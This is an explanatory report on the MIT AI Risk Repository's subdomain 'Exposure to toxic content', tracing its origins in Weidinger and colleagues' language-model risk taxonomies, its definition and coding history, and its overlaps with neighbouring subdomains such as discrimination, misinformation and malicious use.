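# "Exposure to toxic content" in the MIT AI Risk Repository (subdomain 1.2)

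## What is the AI Risk Repository, and what does it mean by "exposure to toxic content"?

The AI Risk Repository is a free public database of AI risks described in published taxonomies, with two classification systems for sorting them. Peter Slattery, Alexander Saeri and eight co-authors released it in August 2024, and researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech maintain it. "Exposure to toxic content" is subdomain 1.2, one of 24 in the repository. It covers AI systems that expose users to harmful, abusive, unsafe or inappropriate material, including slurs, insults and advice on how to commit a crime.

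The repository exists because people who write about AI risk use terms inconsistently. In *The AI risk repository*, the version published in the journal *Patterns*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) compare this to what psychologists call "jingle-jangle fallacies": using one name for different things, or different names for the same thing. Their example is "privacy", which refers to a model leaking sensitive information from its training data in one taxonomy and to freedom from government surveillance in another. A company that had dealt only with the leaks could truthfully report that it had addressed privacy. "Toxicity" is similarly ambiguous, since one reader may think of swearing and another of terrorist propaganda.

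### How the database grew

Slattery and colleagues looked for existing lists of AI risks. In April 2024 they searched Scopus, a large index of academic literature, and seven preprint servers for English-language records that contained a term for AI, a term such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and the word "risk", "harm" or "hazard". Together with references they followed up and suggestions from experts, the search produced 17,288 unique records. Two reviewers screened 7,945 of them, using software that learns from each decision and shows the records most likely to be relevant first. Their conditions for stopping included finding 50 irrelevant records in a row.

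That left 9,343 records unread. The team already knew of four relevant papers, and the software's first ranking model placed one of them several thousand records down the queue. When the reviewers switched to a different model, that paper appeared within the first two records. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43, of which 21 came from the search, 13 from following citations and 9 from experts.

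The reviewers wanted broad classifications, so they left out any document about a single category of risk, a single industry or a single tool. A taxonomy devoted wholly to hate speech, for example, would not qualify. The repository's material on toxic content therefore comes from broader surveys of AI risk that include a heading or two on the subject.

This report calls the taxonomies that passed "source documents". The team copied every risk category and subcategory from them into a spreadsheet, with its description and page number. Each of these is an entry. The team kept the original authors' wording and tried not to interpret it, which makes the database easy to check against its sources but also rather uneven. Some entries run to a paragraph, while others are a bare phrase, such as "damage to political and economic institutions", which Slattery and colleagues mention as too broad to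 classify. Two documents that both warn of hate speech supply two entries. The number of entries therefore measures how finely and how often authors have listed risks and should not be read as a count of separate dangers, although Slattery and colleagues at one point speak of "distinct risks".

Any figure from the repository needs a version attached, because the database has more than doubled. The first release, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) described in the preprint of *The AI Risk Repository*, held 777 entries from 43 documents and had 23 subdomains. The journal version has 1,725 entries from 74 documents and 24 subdomains. The steps between them appear in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), a notice from the project that now houses the database:

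| Release | Documents added | Documents in total | Entries added (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, August 2024 | 43 | 43 | 770 |
| Version 2, December 2024 | 13 | 56 | 300 |
| Version 3, April 2025 | 9 | 65 | 600 |
| Version 4, December 2025 | 9 | 74 | 200 |

The rounded additions come to about 1,870, more than the published 1,725, so the journal's figure is safer to cite. Version 4 is still current. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's index of resources lists nothing later, and the journal article, published on 30 March 2026, uses the same 74 documents. The project's *About Us* page still gives a count of "more than 1,600 risks" from more than 65 frameworks, which fits version 3.

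Two of the 74 documents contained no distinct risk categories, so they supplied no entries. Slattery and colleagues could assign only 1,506 of the 1,725 entries to a subject area, because the rest gave too little detail or did not describe a risk.

### Two taxonomies, and the place of 1.2

Some of the source documents sort risks by how, when or why they come about, while others sort them by the harm that follows. Slattery and colleagues found that they could not fit both approaches into one workable scheme, so they made a separate scheme for each.

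The Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes a risk, whether the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each question has an "other" option for unclear cases. The Domain Taxonomy sorts entries by type of hazard or harm. It has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. These are divided into subdomains, the newest of which covers risks from interactions between AI systems.

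A reader can use the two taxonomies together, and the 2024 preprint illustrates this with the domain that contains toxic content. Some sources describe the risk that developers will train a system on toxic material before release, while others describe the risk that a released system will inadvertently show such material to people. Filtering by timing separates these risks, which involve the same subject but could be addressed at different points.

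Within the first domain, 1.2 sits between two subdomains about groups. Subdomain 1.1, "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", covers AI that treats people unequally, often because of race, gender or another sensitive characteristic. A typical case is a model that wrongly turns down mortgage applicants from one group. Subdomain 1.3, "Unequal performance across groups", covers systems that work less well for some people, such as a language model that learned from a handful of languages and serves speakers of others badly. Both require some people to be worse off than others, but exposure to toxic content does not. For example, a chatbot that showed the same unwanted pornography to all its users would fall under 1.2 even though it hadn't discriminated against anyone.

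So the three subdomains have little in common conceptually. In its summary of the domain, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* just lists unfair treatment, exposure to harmful content and unequal performance. The grouping comes largely from an earlier classification by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which was the repository's starting point.

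### The short definition, clause by clause

Slattery and colleagues define every subdomain in a few lines. The definition of 1.2 begins, "AI that exposes users to harmful, abusive, unsafe, or inappropriate content."

In subdomain 1.2, the AI itself exposes people to toxic content. This distinguishes it from the domain for malicious actors, where each definition begins with "using AI systems" and so involves a person who uses AI to cause harm. Generating a humiliating sexual image of a colleague, for example, falls under subdomain 4.3, which lists that case.

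The short definition describes the people exposed as users. Read strictly, this excludes bystanders, such as someone who sees a chatbot's racist text after another person posts it on a forum. Slattery and colleagues probably did not mean to exclude them, since their longer description uses the phrase "the people who are exposed", but most readers will see the short definition.

The definition uses "exposes" broadly. It covers a chatbot that writes a slur to its user and, on its face, a recommendation system that shows a user a violent video made by somebody else. It also applies whether or not the user asked for the content. People often request some of the things it lists, although "exposes" suggests an unpleasant surprise.

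Slattery and colleagues do not define the four adjectives individually, and they describe different things. "Harmful" and "unsafe" concern what the material may lead to, "abusive" concerns how it treats somebody, and "inappropriate" depends on a standard of what belongs in a given setting. Because the adjectives are joined by "or", material needs to fit only one of them.

The next sentence adds that exposure "may involve providing advice or encouraging action". This part of the definition is furthest from the everyday sense of "toxic", because it covers what users might do after reading as well as how they feel. It can include polite instructions for breaking the law, which may contain no offensive words and so get past a filter that looks only for those. The word "may" means that advice or encouragement isn't required, so hateful text that doesn't advise anyone to do anything still counts.

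The definition then gives two lists of examples. The first has hate speech, violence, extremism, illegal acts and child sexual abuse material. The second, presented as content that violates "community norms", has profanity, inflammatory political speech and pornography.

Most of the first list concerns serious harm or crime, though to varying degrees. Child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, but hate speech laws differ by country, and an account of violence may be a news report. What belongs on the second list depends on who is judging. A swear word that is inappropriate in a homework helper for children might be acceptable in a tool for writing crime novels, and what counts as politically inflammatory is itself a political dispute. Slattery and colleagues do not say whose norms apply, such as those of a platform, a country or an age group.

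An entry about swearing and an entry about the sexual abuse of children can both be filed under 1.2, so the label alone doesn't show how grave the risk is. A reader has to open the entry and read the original description to find out.

The definition has hardly changed between versions. It is word for word the same in the 2024 preprint and the journal article, apart from a misprinted full stop after "unsafe" in the journal. On the website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative adds "creating" and "describing" to the second sentence's list of what exposure may involve. "Creating" makes explicit that content the system itself produces counts, which the papers only imply with the verb "exposes". "Describing" covers a system that depicts violence without recommending it. The examples are the same in all three texts, so any change in the number of 1.2 entries from one version to the next is not obviously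 due to a change in the definition.

### The longer description: harm and mechanism

Supplemental Note S2 of the journal article describes each subdomain more fully. Slattery and colleagues begin their account of toxic content by saying that some content can harm the people exposed to it, with effects ranging from momentary discomfort to psychological, social or physical consequences that are significant, lasting or both. They cite no study of exposed users for this range and do not estimate how often exposure causes the most serious harm, so the range does little more than describe what the category could include.

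They explain that harmful speech is common on the internet, especially on social media, and that developers commonly train AI models on vast amounts of internet data. The models can learn the patterns of that speech and reproduce them in their output. This can happen without any ill will from the developer or the user.

This explains output that resembles what people post online, such as slurs, threats or extremist slogans, quite well, but it explains dangerous advice less well. A model may answer a new question by combining facts that were harmless in their original sources, in which case it isn't reproducing a pattern of harmful speech. Slattery and colleagues also don't discuss what happens between training and use. Developers filter data and train models to refuse certain requests, and some users try to get around the refusals. (Deliberate attacks of this last kind fall under the subdomain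 for security vulnerabilities.) The mechanism in the note is probably the most familiar route to toxic content, but the definition also covers content produced in other ways.

The note then calls "toxic content" an "umbrella term", in the context of large language models, for harmful, abusive, unsafe and offensive material that violates community standards. It groups the kinds that source documents mention most often:

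- content that promotes or encourages unlawful activities, hate, extremism or violence;
- hazardous advice, or misleading advice where the stakes are high;
- unwelcome or deeply offensive explicit material, for which the examples are profanity, pornography and child sexual abuse imagery.

These groups differ from the two lists in the short definition. Child sexual abuse material, which the short definition lists among crimes, appears here with swearing and pornography. Inflammatory political speech is missing. Advice is a kind of content here, whereas the short definition treats it as something that exposure may involve. Bad advice on a serious matter is also close to what the repository covers in a separate subdomain for false or misleading information. Neither text names suicide or self-harm, though "hazardous advice" could include them. The examples in both texts are best read as illustrations.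 Slattery and colleagues did not divide 1.2 any further, and the database's numbering does not separate kinds of toxic content.

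## How did Weidinger and colleagues' "toxic language" become this category?

Subdomain 1.2 goes back to "toxic language", one of 21 risks of language models described in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021). The paper sorted these risks into six areas and placed toxic language in the first, "Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity". That area also covered stereotyping and unfair discrimination, norms that exclude people (such as a definition of "family" that leaves out single parents), and poorer performance for some languages and social groups.

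Subdomain 1.2 developed indirectly from the 2021 item. Slattery and colleagues formally started from a later conference paper, in which the item already had a different name. They then renamed it twice, and wrote its definition only after going through all 777 entries of the first release.

### What "toxic language" meant in 2021

Weidinger and colleagues found no agreed definition of toxic speech or hate speech, so they listed what proposed definitions often include: profanity, insults, threats, sexually explicit content, demeaning language, attacks on someone's identity, and language that incites violence. They added hostility towards people because of real or perceived innate characteristics. They thought such language could cause offence, psychological harm and, where it incites violence, material harm.

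Most of this list concerns how people are spoken to or about. It has no item for dangerous advice, and it doesn't mention extremism or child sexual abuse material, which are both in the repository's definition.

Weidinger and colleagues traced the risk to training data, as the repository later did. They pointed out that a model that accurately imitates its training text can do very well at the task its developers set and still cause social harm.

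Weidinger and colleagues also stressed that toxicity depends on context. "Queer" was long a slur, but many LGBT+ people now use it to describe themselves. Other reclaimed slurs remain acceptable only when members of the group use them. A factual statement about sex may be educational in one setting and profane in another. Developers could try to adjust for each user's identity, but Weidinger and colleagues expected this to raise problems of bias, stereotyping and privacy. In the repository's short definition, the phrase "community norms" comes closest to this discussion.

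The 2021 paper illustrates each risk with an invented exchange between a user and a model. In the toxic language example, the user asks what to do tomorrow. Weidinger and colleagues described the model's reply as vulgar and full of toxic language and slurs, but didn't write it out. Because the user asked an innocent question, the example is narrower than 1.2, which also covers harmful material that somebody has requested.

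### The evidence available at the time

Weidinger and colleagues marked each risk as either "observed" or "anticipated", and they put toxic language among the observed ones. They gave three examples:

- Gehman and colleagues (2020) used a set of test prompts called *RealToxicityPrompts* and showed that language models could slide into toxic text even when the prompt looked harmless.
- Wallace and colleagues (2020) reported that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had caused offence by inventing a conversation about transgender rights between two real users.
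- Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay produced hate speech and denied the Holocaust before the company took it down. Weidinger and colleagues classed Tay as an "adjacent" technology.

None of these examples includes a figure for how often models produced toxic text. Weidinger and colleagues did report rates for stereotypes, including a test in which the model GPT-3 linked "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases. So the evidence on toxic language established that systems of the time could produce it, sometimes after an innocent prompt, but not how often. Weidinger and colleagues finished their work in the summer of 2021 and called it a snapshot in time. Their evidence explains why the taxonomy includes toxic language, but it doesn't show how current models behave.

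### The warning about filters

Much of the 2021 discussion is about what can go wrong when developers try to remove toxic text. Weidinger and colleagues cited studies in which detection software wrongly flagged text from historically marginalised groups more often than other text, especially if it was in African American English. Methods for making a model's output less toxic also worked less well for these groups.

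If developers clean their training data with a detector that mistakes ordinary African American English for abuse, they will throw out harmless text, and the model will have less of that dialect to learn from. Weidinger and colleagues warned in their abstract that measures against toxic speech can unintentionally lower a model's performance for some social groups.

Refusing to discuss sensitive topics also has drawbacks. Weidinger and colleagues imagined a system that returns nothing when a prompt begins "the Holocaust was" but responds normally to "the Cultural Revolution was". Such a system might avoid some hate speech, but it would also help erase shared knowledge of history, especially if people used it as an encyclopedia. The researchers also pointed to online platforms that had mistaken sex education for adult content and made it harder to find.

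The short definition of 1.2 omits these side effects. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, so a company could truthfully record progress on 1.2 while its new filter made the product worse for some speakers. It would notice the problem only if it also checked the separate subdomain for unequal performance.

### Why the repository started from the 2022 paper

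Slattery and colleagues built the Domain Taxonomy using best-fit framework synthesis, in which reviewers start with an existing classification and revise it until it fits the material they have collected. They chose a framework, used it to sort a sample of entries, looked for themes among the entries that did not fit, changed the categories and sorted another sample.

Starting with a framework saves reviewers from inventing every category themselves, but it also influences what they notice. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the framework is a "lens" that may separate their results from the perspectives of the original papers. They tried to limit this problem by sorting entries according to their exact wording.

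Slattery and colleagues started with the framework in *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, a 2022 conference paper by Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues. They preferred the family of papers it belongs to because those papers were among the most cited in the review, their categories covered a wide range of risks and appeared in many other taxonomies, and the team had revised the categories over several publications. The third publication in the family is *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues.

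The citation argument applies better to the first two papers than to the third. In May 2024 Google Scholar listed 644 citations for the 2021 paper and 340 for the 2022 paper, the two highest counts in the review, but only 40 for the 2023 paper, which had been out for less time. Citations show that researchers know a taxonomy, which is useful if the aim is a common vocabulary, but they are weak evidence that the taxonomy divides the risks well. Breadth is a better reason for choosing the framework, although it was designed for language models, and the 2021 paper expressly left out risks from systems that combine language with images or robotics. Slattery and colleagues give no separate reason for choosing the 2022 paper over the more cited 2021 paper.

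The 2022 version dropped the word "toxic" from both names. The first area became "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion", and the relevant item became "Hate speech and offensive language".

The coding rules also drew on the other two papers, from 2021 and 2023. To decide whether an entry belonged to a category, the coder compared its description with the one in the 2022 paper. Slattery and colleagues then added descriptions of near-identical risks from the other two. The preprint's methods section places this addition in the initial coding, while Supplemental Note S4 of the journal article lists it among the changes made after the first round. Either way, the 2021 account of toxic language could influence the sorting, even though it was not the formal starting point.

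### Three rounds of sorting

Note S4 records how the names changed.

| Stage | Name of the first area | Name of the item |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity | Toxic language |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 | Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion | Hate speech and offensive language |
| After the first 100 entries | Discrimination, Offensive content, and Exclusion | Offensive content |
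| After another 100 entries | Discrimination & toxicity | Exposure to toxic content |
| After the remaining 577 entries | Discrimination & toxicity | Exposure to toxic content, now with a definition |

Alexander Saeri sorted the first 100 entries and discussed the results with Peter Slattery. The most common problem was that the 2022 framework had no place for technical failures or for weaknesses in the security of AI systems, so they added one. Some entries fit an existing area but none of the items within it, so they added some items and renamed others. Slattery and colleagues give the change from "Hate speech and offensive language" to "Offensive content" as their example of renaming, but they don't identify the entries that prompted it. The new name was broader because "content" includes images and video, and because the item no longer seemed to be mainly about attacks on groups.

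Saeri then sorted another 100 entries, checked the first 100 again and discussed the results with Slattery, Neil Thompson and someone with the initials "JS". No listed author has those initials, so they are probably a misprint.

This time the team was concerned that the categories were too closely tied to language models. Some source documents dealt with algorithmic systems, machine learning or artificial general intelligence, so the team widened several names and criteria to cover decisions and actions other than writing text in reply to a prompt. "Offensive content" became "Exposure to toxic content" in this revision.

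Slattery and colleagues do not explain why they chose each word in the name. "Exposure" suits their stated purpose because a system can expose people to material that it did not write. That purpose explains the return of "toxic" less easily, since the word applies to language no less than "offensive" does. One guess is that "toxic" seemed a better fit for material that is dangerous without being rude.

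In the third round, Saeri sorted the remaining 577 entries and presented the taxonomy to all the co-authors. The name of 1.2 stayed the same. The co-authors who had helped with coding or given feedback wrote the short definitions together, aiming for wording that both experts and non-experts could follow. Jess Graham wrote the longer descriptions, using the categories and the entries already in them, and all the authors reviewed the result. The team then used both versions to settle what each subdomain meant.

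For the first release, the definition of 1.2 summarised entries that Saeri had already grouped. While sorting, Saeri had the category's current name and the descriptions from the Weidinger papers, but not today's definition. Note S4 mentions no later check of the 777 entries against the finished wording. If an older entry seems out of place under 1.2, part of the reason may be that one person sorted it without the finished definition. The project added another 948 entries after the definition was written.

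### The sources of the longer description

The description of toxic content in Supplemental Note S2 cites only the 2023 Weidinger paper, although Slattery and colleagues count all three Weidinger papers as covering 1.2. The citations leave out most of the category's history, including the 2021 paper's section on toxic language and the 2022 paper, from which the sorting began.

Graham may have preferred the 2023 paper because it covers generative AI in general and so suits the widened category better. Even so, Note S2's explanation of how models come to reproduce toxic speech is very close to the one Weidinger and colleagues gave in 2021. The resemblance doesn't prove that Graham used the 2021 paper, because this explanation was familiar by 2024 and could have come from another source document.

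The description of 1.2 also cites *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023), by Shelby and colleagues, which is a stranger choice. In their table of what each document covers, Slattery and colleagues list ten subdomains for this paper, including the other two in the same domain, but not 1.2.

This need not be a mistake, because the coders put each entry into the single most relevant subdomain, and a passage that mentions abusive material can belong to an entry filed elsewhere. Slattery and colleagues also cite Shelby and colleagues on sexual images made without the subject's consent, which they discuss under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Still, the citations in Note S2 are a poor guide to which documents supplied entries to 1.2. Filtering the database gives a more reliable list.

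At least some of the supporting literature comes from outside the 74 source documents. The supplement's references include a systematic review of online hate speech by Castaño-Pulgarín and colleagues (2021), which probably supports the statement that harmful speech is common on the internet.

### Where the clause on advice may have come from

The short definition of 1.2 allows for content that gives advice or encourages action, and it lists "illegal acts" among its examples. Nothing in the 2021 section on toxic language corresponds to this. The closest match is "Leading users to perform unethical or illegal actions", a risk that Weidinger and colleagues placed in a different area of the same taxonomy, "Misinformation Harms". Their overview table describes it as "nudging or advising" users to perform such actions, which is even closer to the repository's wording.

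Weidinger and colleagues were concerned with poor or false information, which might lead people to do something they would not otherwise have done. But the definition of 1.2 does not require the advice to be false, so correct instructions for breaking into a house would fit it as well as incorrect ones.

Harmful information that is true is closest to another area in the 2021 paper, "Information Hazards". Weidinger and colleagues introduced that area with the example of telling someone how to avoid taxes, exploit another person or cover up a crime, but the risks they listed there were about leaking or inferring private and other sensitive information. The advice clause in 1.2 therefore resembles parts of two areas that the 2021 taxonomy kept separate from toxic language.

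Slattery and colleagues do not say that the clause comes from either of them. The list of risks they reproduce from the 2022 paper has no item on unethical or illegal actions. That list may be incomplete, because it contains 20 risks, while the abstract, in an archive copy listed under the co-author Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022), gives the total as 21. The 2021 wording could have reached the repository when the team expanded the coding rules. But the clause is at least as likely to reflect entries from other source documents that Saeri had placed under 1.2, since the team wrote the definition after the entries were sorted.

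## Where does the category stop and other subdomains begin?

The repository's domains overlap, but coders assign each entry only to the most relevant subdomain. Slattery and colleagues give the example of disinformation written by AI, which fits both misinformation and malicious use. A risk that involves toxic content can therefore appear outside 1.2.

Coders judge relevance from the source's wording, without guessing what its authors meant. One person codes each entry and discusses it with the team where needed. According to the AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024), since the second release a single author has extracted and coded the entries from new documents and flagged unclear ones for the core team.

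The "other" option in the Causal Taxonomy at least shows a reader that an entry didn't fit neatly. The Domain Taxonomy has no such option, although the team coded some entries to a whole domain without choosing a subdomain. Someone who filters the database for 1.2 won't see that related entries are filed elsewhere.

Two records show how the coders applied the rule. A table in the journal article's supplement shows which subdomains each source document's entries fall under, but not the individual entries. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial website that republishes much of the database, shows individual entries. It lists 63 under 1.2, roughly half as many as the article's percentages imply, so an entry missing from the site may still be in the database.

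The numbering of two neighbouring subdomains can also confuse readers because it differs between sources. In the journal article, 4.2 covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and 4.3 covers fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative swaps these numbers on its website. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, uses 4.3 for fraud, as the article does.

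Many cases are easy to place. The hypothetical ones below fit the repository's wording without much strain.

| Neighbour (journal numbering) | Case for the neighbour | Case for 1.2 | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | A model politely describes an ethnic group as lazy | A chatbot calls its user a slur | Content |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | A chatbot answers less accurately in Swahili than in English | A chatbot insults users in every language | Difference between groups |
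| 3.1 False or misleading information | A chatbot gives the wrong date for a battle | A chatbot gives accurate instructions for making an illegal drug | Falsehood |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | A terrorist group uses AI to design a nerve agent | A chatbot praises a terrorist attack | User's intent, and scale |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | A man makes a fake nude of his ex-wife to humiliate her | An image generator returns pornography when asked for a beach scene | User's intent |
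| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | A lonely user grows dependent on a chatbot and follows its bad advice | A chatbot urges a first-time user to hurt himself | Reliance |

### Stereotypes, slurs and worse service

Subdomain 1.1 includes the "unfair representation" of groups, and its longer description mentions text and images that reinforce stereotypes or present some people as having lower status. Subdomain 1.2 includes hate speech among its examples. A polite stereotype therefore belongs in 1.1 and a slur in 1.2, but plenty of hateful text fits both. A chatbot that calls an ethnic group vermin misrepresents the group and also abuses any member who reads the reply. Neither definition has priority, so it is unclear which subdomain this case belongs in.

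*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot test from the industry body MLCommons, with prompts in 12 hazard categories ranging from violent crimes to defamation. A response fails the "hate" category if it demeans or dehumanises people because of sensitive personal characteristics, which would include many stereotypes. Yet the supplement's table shows no entry from this benchmark in 1.1. The coders evidently didn't treat its hate category as discrimination, and 1.2 is by far the most likely place for it.

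The border with 1.3 is clearer, because that subdomain requires accuracy or effectiveness to be "dependent on group membership". A difficult case would be a chatbot whose safety training worked mainly in English and which therefore abused Swahili speakers more often. The abuse fits 1.2 and the difference between language groups fits 1.3, so the same fault could appear in the database under either, depending on whether the source describes the abusive replies or the weaker safeguards.

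### Dangerous advice and false advice

Dangerous false advice can fall under both 1.2 and 3.1, so accuracy alone doesn't separate the two subdomains. The longer description of 1.2 includes "hazardous or misleading high-risk advice". The one for 3.1 gives the example of a language model whose misleading information about medical drugs leads somebody to harm themselves or others. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a painkiller as safe, its answer fits both descriptions, and the text doesn't make clear which subdomain is more relevant.

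For the MLCommons benchmark, Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to check medical, legal, financial and electoral advice only for a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional, and not for accuracy. An answer that gives a wrong dose could therefore pass if it includes a disclaimer, while one that gives the correct dose fails without it. This "specialized advice" category and "sexual content" make up a group called contextual hazards. PromptRiskDB lists the group under 1.2 on its page *Contextual Hazards*, which is reasonable for a test that ignores whether advice is true.

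The supplement's table also places at least one of the benchmark's entries in 3.1. This is probably defamation, the only one of the 12 hazards whose definition requires a false statement. Falsehood may therefore determine the subdomain when it is part of how a source defines the risk. The choice is easy for some headings. In PromptRiskDB's *AI Risks*, "Misleading Information" is under 3.1 and "Controversial Opinions" is under 1.2.

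### Crimes, weapons and the user's intent

Subdomain 4.2 covers people who use AI to develop weapons or cause mass harm, while 1.2 covers advice and lists illegal acts among its examples of toxic content. Suppose a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent. If a source describes terrorists who use the chatbot to make one, the entry belongs in 4.2. If the source describes a chatbot that gives the instructions to anyone who asks, 1.2 and 7.2 (dangerous capabilities) also fit. The user's intent would separate some of these cases, but the coders avoid inferring intent, so it helps only where the source mentions it.

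The causal codes broadly support this reading. Slattery and colleagues name an AI system as the cause in 84% of entries in 1.2 and humans in only 9%. They name humans as the cause in 76% of entries in 4.2 and 81% in 4.3.

The coders also appear to have divided physical hazards by scale, putting weapons of mass harm in 4.2 and most other physical hazards in 1.2. The MLCommons benchmark has a "physical hazards" group made up of violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. "Physical Hazards" is the most common source heading among the 1.2 entries on PromptRiskDB, but the supplement's table also records an entry from the benchmark in 4.2, almost certainly the one on indiscriminate weapons.

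The repository gives no threshold for this division. A bomb intended for one person could fit either subdomain. The benchmark's definition of violent crimes includes terrorism and genocide, so scale doesn't cleanly separate the categories there either.

### When the victim is the person in the picture

Fake sexual images of real people fall under 4.3, which lists "humiliating or sexual imagery" among its examples. The word "exposure" in 1.2 describes their harm poorly. If a man makes a fake nude image of his ex-wife, she is the victim, even if she never sees it. The longer description of 1.2 is about harm to the people exposed to content, which leaves her out. The man does see the image, but he wanted to, so it hasn't harmed him in the way that 1.2 describes.

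However, 4.3 is about gaining a personal advantage over others. If an image generator produced a nude image of a real actress after an innocent request for her portrait, nobody would have sought an advantage. The user's exposure to an unwanted sexual image would fit 1.2, but on a strict reading neither definition would cover the harm to the actress.

Coders can't treat exposure as a strict test for 1.2, because its definition lists child sexual abuse material. The gravest harm from this material is to the child and doesn't depend on who views it. If an abuser makes such images of a real child for blackmail, 4.3 also fits, since it lists both blackmail and sexual imagery. The text has no rule for choosing between 1.2 and 4.3.

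The choice of subdomain may depend in practice on how a source frames the risk. The hazards in the MLCommons benchmark include sexual harassment, the sharing of intimate images without consent, and fraud. These are close to the subject of subdomain 4.3, but the supplement's table lists no entry from the benchmark under 4.3. In the benchmark, Ghosh and colleagues define every hazard by what a chatbot's response contains or encourages, so the coders probably took the chatbot, not a malicious user, to be the source of the risk.

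### A user in a mental health crisis

The longer description of 5.1 contains the clearest border case in the repository. A person in a mental health crisis has formed a connection with an AI and asks it for psychotherapy, and it gives "insensitive or destructive advice". Slattery and colleagues put this in 5.1 because the person trusts the AI more than its abilities justify.

If the person had never used the chatbot before and received the same reply, the case could still fall under subdomain 5.1, which also covers the inappropriate use of AI in critical situations. But 1.2 would fit at least as well, because it covers unsafe content and encouragement to act. The repository's own example clearly belongs in 5.1 only because the person already had a relationship with the chatbot. Without that detail, the repository's text is ambiguous.

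The MLCommons benchmark can't measure such a relationship because it tests one prompt and one response at a time. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this misses the cumulative effects of repeated use. A response fails the self-harm category if it enables, encourages or endorses suicide, self-injury or disordered eating, whatever the user's history. That definition would seem to belong in 1.2, but the supplement's table puts at least one of the benchmark's entries in 5.1. The entry could be self-harm or specialized advice, where users might rely on a chatbot instead of a doctor. In either case, the coders used 5.1 for a source that doesn't measure reliance.

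### Entries that cover several subjects

Some entries are harder to place because they put several risks under one heading. PromptRiskDB's page *Risk area 1* reproduces the entry for the whole first area of the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, from which 1.2 developed. Its description ranges from stereotypes to unequal performance, and 1.1 and 1.3 match parts of it just as well as 1.2 does. The coders chose 1.2, perhaps because the description opens with the harms that speech can create.

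The supplement's table lists entries from the same taxonomy under 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, so the coders seem to have filed its narrower items separately. The general heading is also an entry in 1.2, and its description is partly about unequal performance.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published in 2024, includes an item that PromptRiskDB lists as *Risks from data (Risks of improper content and poisoning in training data)*. The item covers training data that is false, biased, illegal or in breach of intellectual property rights, as well as attackers tampering with the data. These problems can lead to harmful output and make the model less accurate and reliable. The coders filed the item under 1.2 and classified the risk as caused by humans before deployment.

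At that stage no user has seen anything. Placing the item in 1.2 is defensible because it lists harmful output as a consequence. But deliberate poisoning also belongs in 2.2, the subdomain for security vulnerabilities and attacks, because the longer description of 2.2 mentions it. A security team that searched only 2.2 would find other entries from the Chinese framework but miss this one.

PromptRiskDB's general entry on harmful content is also under 1.2. It mentions fraudulent and pornographic material, as well as the intentional creation of disinformation, propaganda and deepfakes. Disinformation campaigns have their own subdomain, 4.1, and intent usually points to malicious use. The entry may have been classified more by its full heading, "Harmful Content - Toxicity", than by these details.

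The rule can produce debatable results, as these three entries show. Determining whether the coders favoured 1.2 over its neighbours would also require examining unclear entries filed elsewhere.

### Is the category too broad?

A critic could object that 1.2 combines risks that have different victims and call for different safeguards. Several source documents make finer distinctions.

The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2024, separates dangerous, violent or hateful content from obscene, degrading or abusive content. A company using the profile could give threats and pornography to different teams and report on them separately. PromptRiskDB lists two entries from the profile under 1.2, most likely these two categories. The supplement's table lists none under 4.3, so the coders didn't put the degrading content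 category there, even though 4.3 includes humiliating imagery.

IBM's *Toxic output risk for AI* defines "toxic" more narrowly, to cover hateful, abusive, profane or obscene content and behaviour such as bullying. This definition would exclude politely worded instructions for a burglary.

The MLCommons scheme also lets people who run a particular product switch off a contextual hazard that doesn't apply, such as sexual content in a service designed to provide it, and still test for hate. The repository gives pornography and hate speech the same code. Ghosh and colleagues also avoid having to choose one category, because a response may violate several and annotators only have to decide whether it is unacceptable under any of them. This suits a pass-or-fail test. A database that people filter by subject needs labels, though it could allow more than one for each entry.

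The argument for a broad category is that Slattery and colleagues wanted a common frame for comparing many schemes. NIST groups hateful content with dangerous content, IBM groups it with obscenity, and Weidinger and colleagues (2022) group it with offensive language. If the repository had adopted one of these divisions, entries from the other schemes would have spanned more than one category. A single broad category can hold them all, though Slattery and colleagues admit that they gave up some precision to be comprehensive.

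That is a good reason for a broad category in an index of other people's taxonomies, but a weaker one in a company's checklist, where a single tick against 1.2 could hide a serious gap. An optional third level, perhaps based on the three groups of content in the longer description, would have kept the shared framework and made the checklist more useful.

The subdomain's breadth also does not clarify its boundaries with other subdomains, and nobody has measured how consistently people apply those boundaries. Slattery and colleagues state that they have not run a formal validation study to test whether independent users can reliably categorise new risks. They recommend using coders from outside the team to test inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different people assign the same category to the same item. They also accept that having two people extract and code every entry would have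 reduced the risk of bias or error.

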